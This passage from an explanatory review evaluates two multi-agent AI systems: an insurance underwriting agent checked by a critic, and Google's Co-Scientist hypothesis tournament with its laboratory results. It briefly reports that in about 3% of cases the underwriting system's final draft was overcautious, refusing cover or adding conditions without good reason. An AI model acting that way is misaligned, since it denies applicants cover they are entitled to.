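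The underwriter sees the revised recommendation with its sources, can question the system about it, and then accepts, changes or rejects it. The agents can read data but cannot issue a policy. In one case, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed the contradiction and recommended cover at the standard rate. The critic noticed it, and the revised draft made cover conditional on settling whether the restaurant served alcohol.

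Roy and Singh used 500 cases from a collection of about 1,000 underwriting conversations published by Snorkel AI, a data company. These prepared cases are tidier than an insurer's actual files would be. Experienced underwriters had agreed on the right decision for each case.

| | First agent alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the underwriters' | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
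| Bad risks it would have accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of using the model, per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic helped most on the 150 complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. On the 100 simple cases, accuracy rose from 98% to 99%, so an insurer could reasonably skip the critic there. In a separate test with 30 deliberately contradictory applications, the first agent detected the contradiction in 13, and the system with the critic detected it in 27.

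About one in eight of this critic's objections was unfounded. An underwriter doesn't have to deal with these one by one, because the first agent receives them and revises the draft. However, in about 3% of cases the final draft was too cautious, refusing cover or adding conditions without good reason, and unfounded objections could be one cause.

The critic nearly doubled the cost of using the model. Roy and Singh did not test one agent working alone with the same budget, which could have used the extra $0.26 to reread the documents and correct its own draft. Their results support reviewing the draft, but don't show that the review requires a separate critic.

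### What the underwriters did

Real underwriters supplied the reference decisions, though Roy and Singh don't say how many took part. Experts reviewed the system's output and classified its errors. The results don't include the decisions that underwriters made after reading a recommendation. Roy and Singh list the share of recommendations that underwriters overrode as one of their measures, but don't report it. The manual process scores 100% because it is scored against the underwriters' own decisions, which leaves no room to measure an improvement.

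The study therefore shows that the agent produces better output with the critic than alone. Whether decisions would improve depends on how carefully people read the output. Without the critic, the drafts are wrong in 8% of cases. If underwriters catch 60% of those errors, 3.2% of final decisions are wrong. With the critic, the drafts are wrong in 4% of cases, so fewer final decisions are wrong as long as underwriters catch more than 20% of the errors.

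The errors that remain have already escaped a critic, so they may be harder to see. They also appear in a document that gives a source for nearly every claim, which invites trust. The underwriter now spends 5 to 10 minutes on a case that used to take about two hours. Before relying on the system, an insurer could plant known errors in some recommendations and measure how many its underwriters catch.

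Roy and Singh also did not follow any policies to see whether the insurer paid out less in claims. They recommend trials in actual use to find out.

### Hypotheses in a tournament

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for researchers to test in the laboratory. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how a set of agents, all running on Gemini 2.0, does this:

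1. A researcher states a goal and any constraints, such as finding an approved drug that might also treat a certain leukaemia.
2. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses.
3. A second agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, as a journal's reviewer would. Web search helps it reject ideas that seem new but are implausible.
4. A third agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
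5. Other agents group near-copies together and rewrite or combine the winners, which then compete again. One agent looks for faults that keep recurring in the reviews and passes them on to the rest.
6. The researcher receives a summary of the top hypotheses and decides which to test.

Researchers can add their own hypotheses or change the direction of the search at any point.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the ratings imply a chance that A will win:

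expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 1200 and B has 1300. A's expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36, and B's is 0.64. A model then compares the two hypotheses in a simulated debate and picks a winner. Each rating changes by:

K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how quickly ratings move. With K at 32, a win for A adds 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and takes the same number from B, so the new ratings are about 1220 and 1280. If B wins, which is the more likely result given their ratings, B gains only about 12 points and A loses the same number. These numbers are an illustration, not Google's settings. The ratings let the system rank a large number of hypotheses without comparing every possible pair.

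A high rating means that the model running the tournament tends to pick a hypothesis over others, not that the hypothesis is true. If that model is biased toward fashionable mechanisms, hypotheses that propose them will rise. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose steadily as the system spent more time on each goal, but Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check these ratings against an independent standard.

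Experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three single models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the evidence that experts find its hypotheses better is weak.

Co-Scientist eventually earned higher ratings than the single models, but it also used more computing. Gottweis and colleagues note that two of those models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing. They did not report a test with equal computing budgets. Such a test could have let one of these models write hypotheses for as long as Co-Scientist ran, then entered the best of them in the same tournament.

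### Which hypotheses survived the laboratory

Researchers tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory, which gives Co-Scientist a kind of evidence that the other two systems lack:

| Research goal | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 drugs that specialists chose after seeing the top 30 suggestions | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia | 3 drugs that specialists chose | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
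| Combinations of drugs for this leukaemia | 7 combinations on two types of leukaemia cell | 5 reinforced each other in one type, 3 in the other, and 2 in both |
| Targets for treating scarring of the liver | Drugs against 3 targets that experts chose | Drugs against 2 targets reduced signs of scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory |
| How certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria | The top-ranked explanation | It matched an unpublished experimental finding |

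KIRA6, the one drug in the second row that worked, halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. Doing the same to non-leukaemic control cells took 180 nanomolar, so some doses might harm that cancer and spare other cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, roughly five and ten times the concentration that harmed the control cells, so the drug looks unpromising for patients with those types.

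Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated, but the cell experiments can't show whether that would work. Gottweis and colleagues themselves stress that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the related point that people can mistake an experiment-ready hypothesis from such a system for a broader discovery.

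In the bacterial case, researchers had found by experiment that the DNA enters new species by using the tails of different viruses, but had not yet published the finding. They gave Co-Scientist the question with little background, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct answer that wasn't in the published literature. However, the researchers chose a question they knew had an answer, and we can't tell from one match how often the system's top-ranked hypotheses are right.

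These experiments show that some of the output was good, but not that it helped researchers choose better. Specialists picked the drugs from Co-Scientist's suggestions, so they deserve part of the credit for the three successes out of five. Gottweis and colleagues did not compare these drugs with a set that similar specialists had chosen without the system. Those specialists might also have had three successes out of five.

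Whether outcomes improved depends on whose outcomes you mean. A drug that inhibits leukaemia cells is already a useful result for a laboratory seeking a lead to pursue, but patients are no better off until a clinical trial shows that the drug helps them.

A fairly cheap experiment could test both the decisions and the tournament. One group of specialists would choose five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and a second group would choose five using only their usual sources. The laboratory would test all ten, plus five from the bottom of Co-Scientist's ranking, without knowing the source of each drug. If the low-ranked drugs inhibited leukaemia cells as often as the specialists' picks from the top 30, the ratings would not help in choosing which drugs to test.
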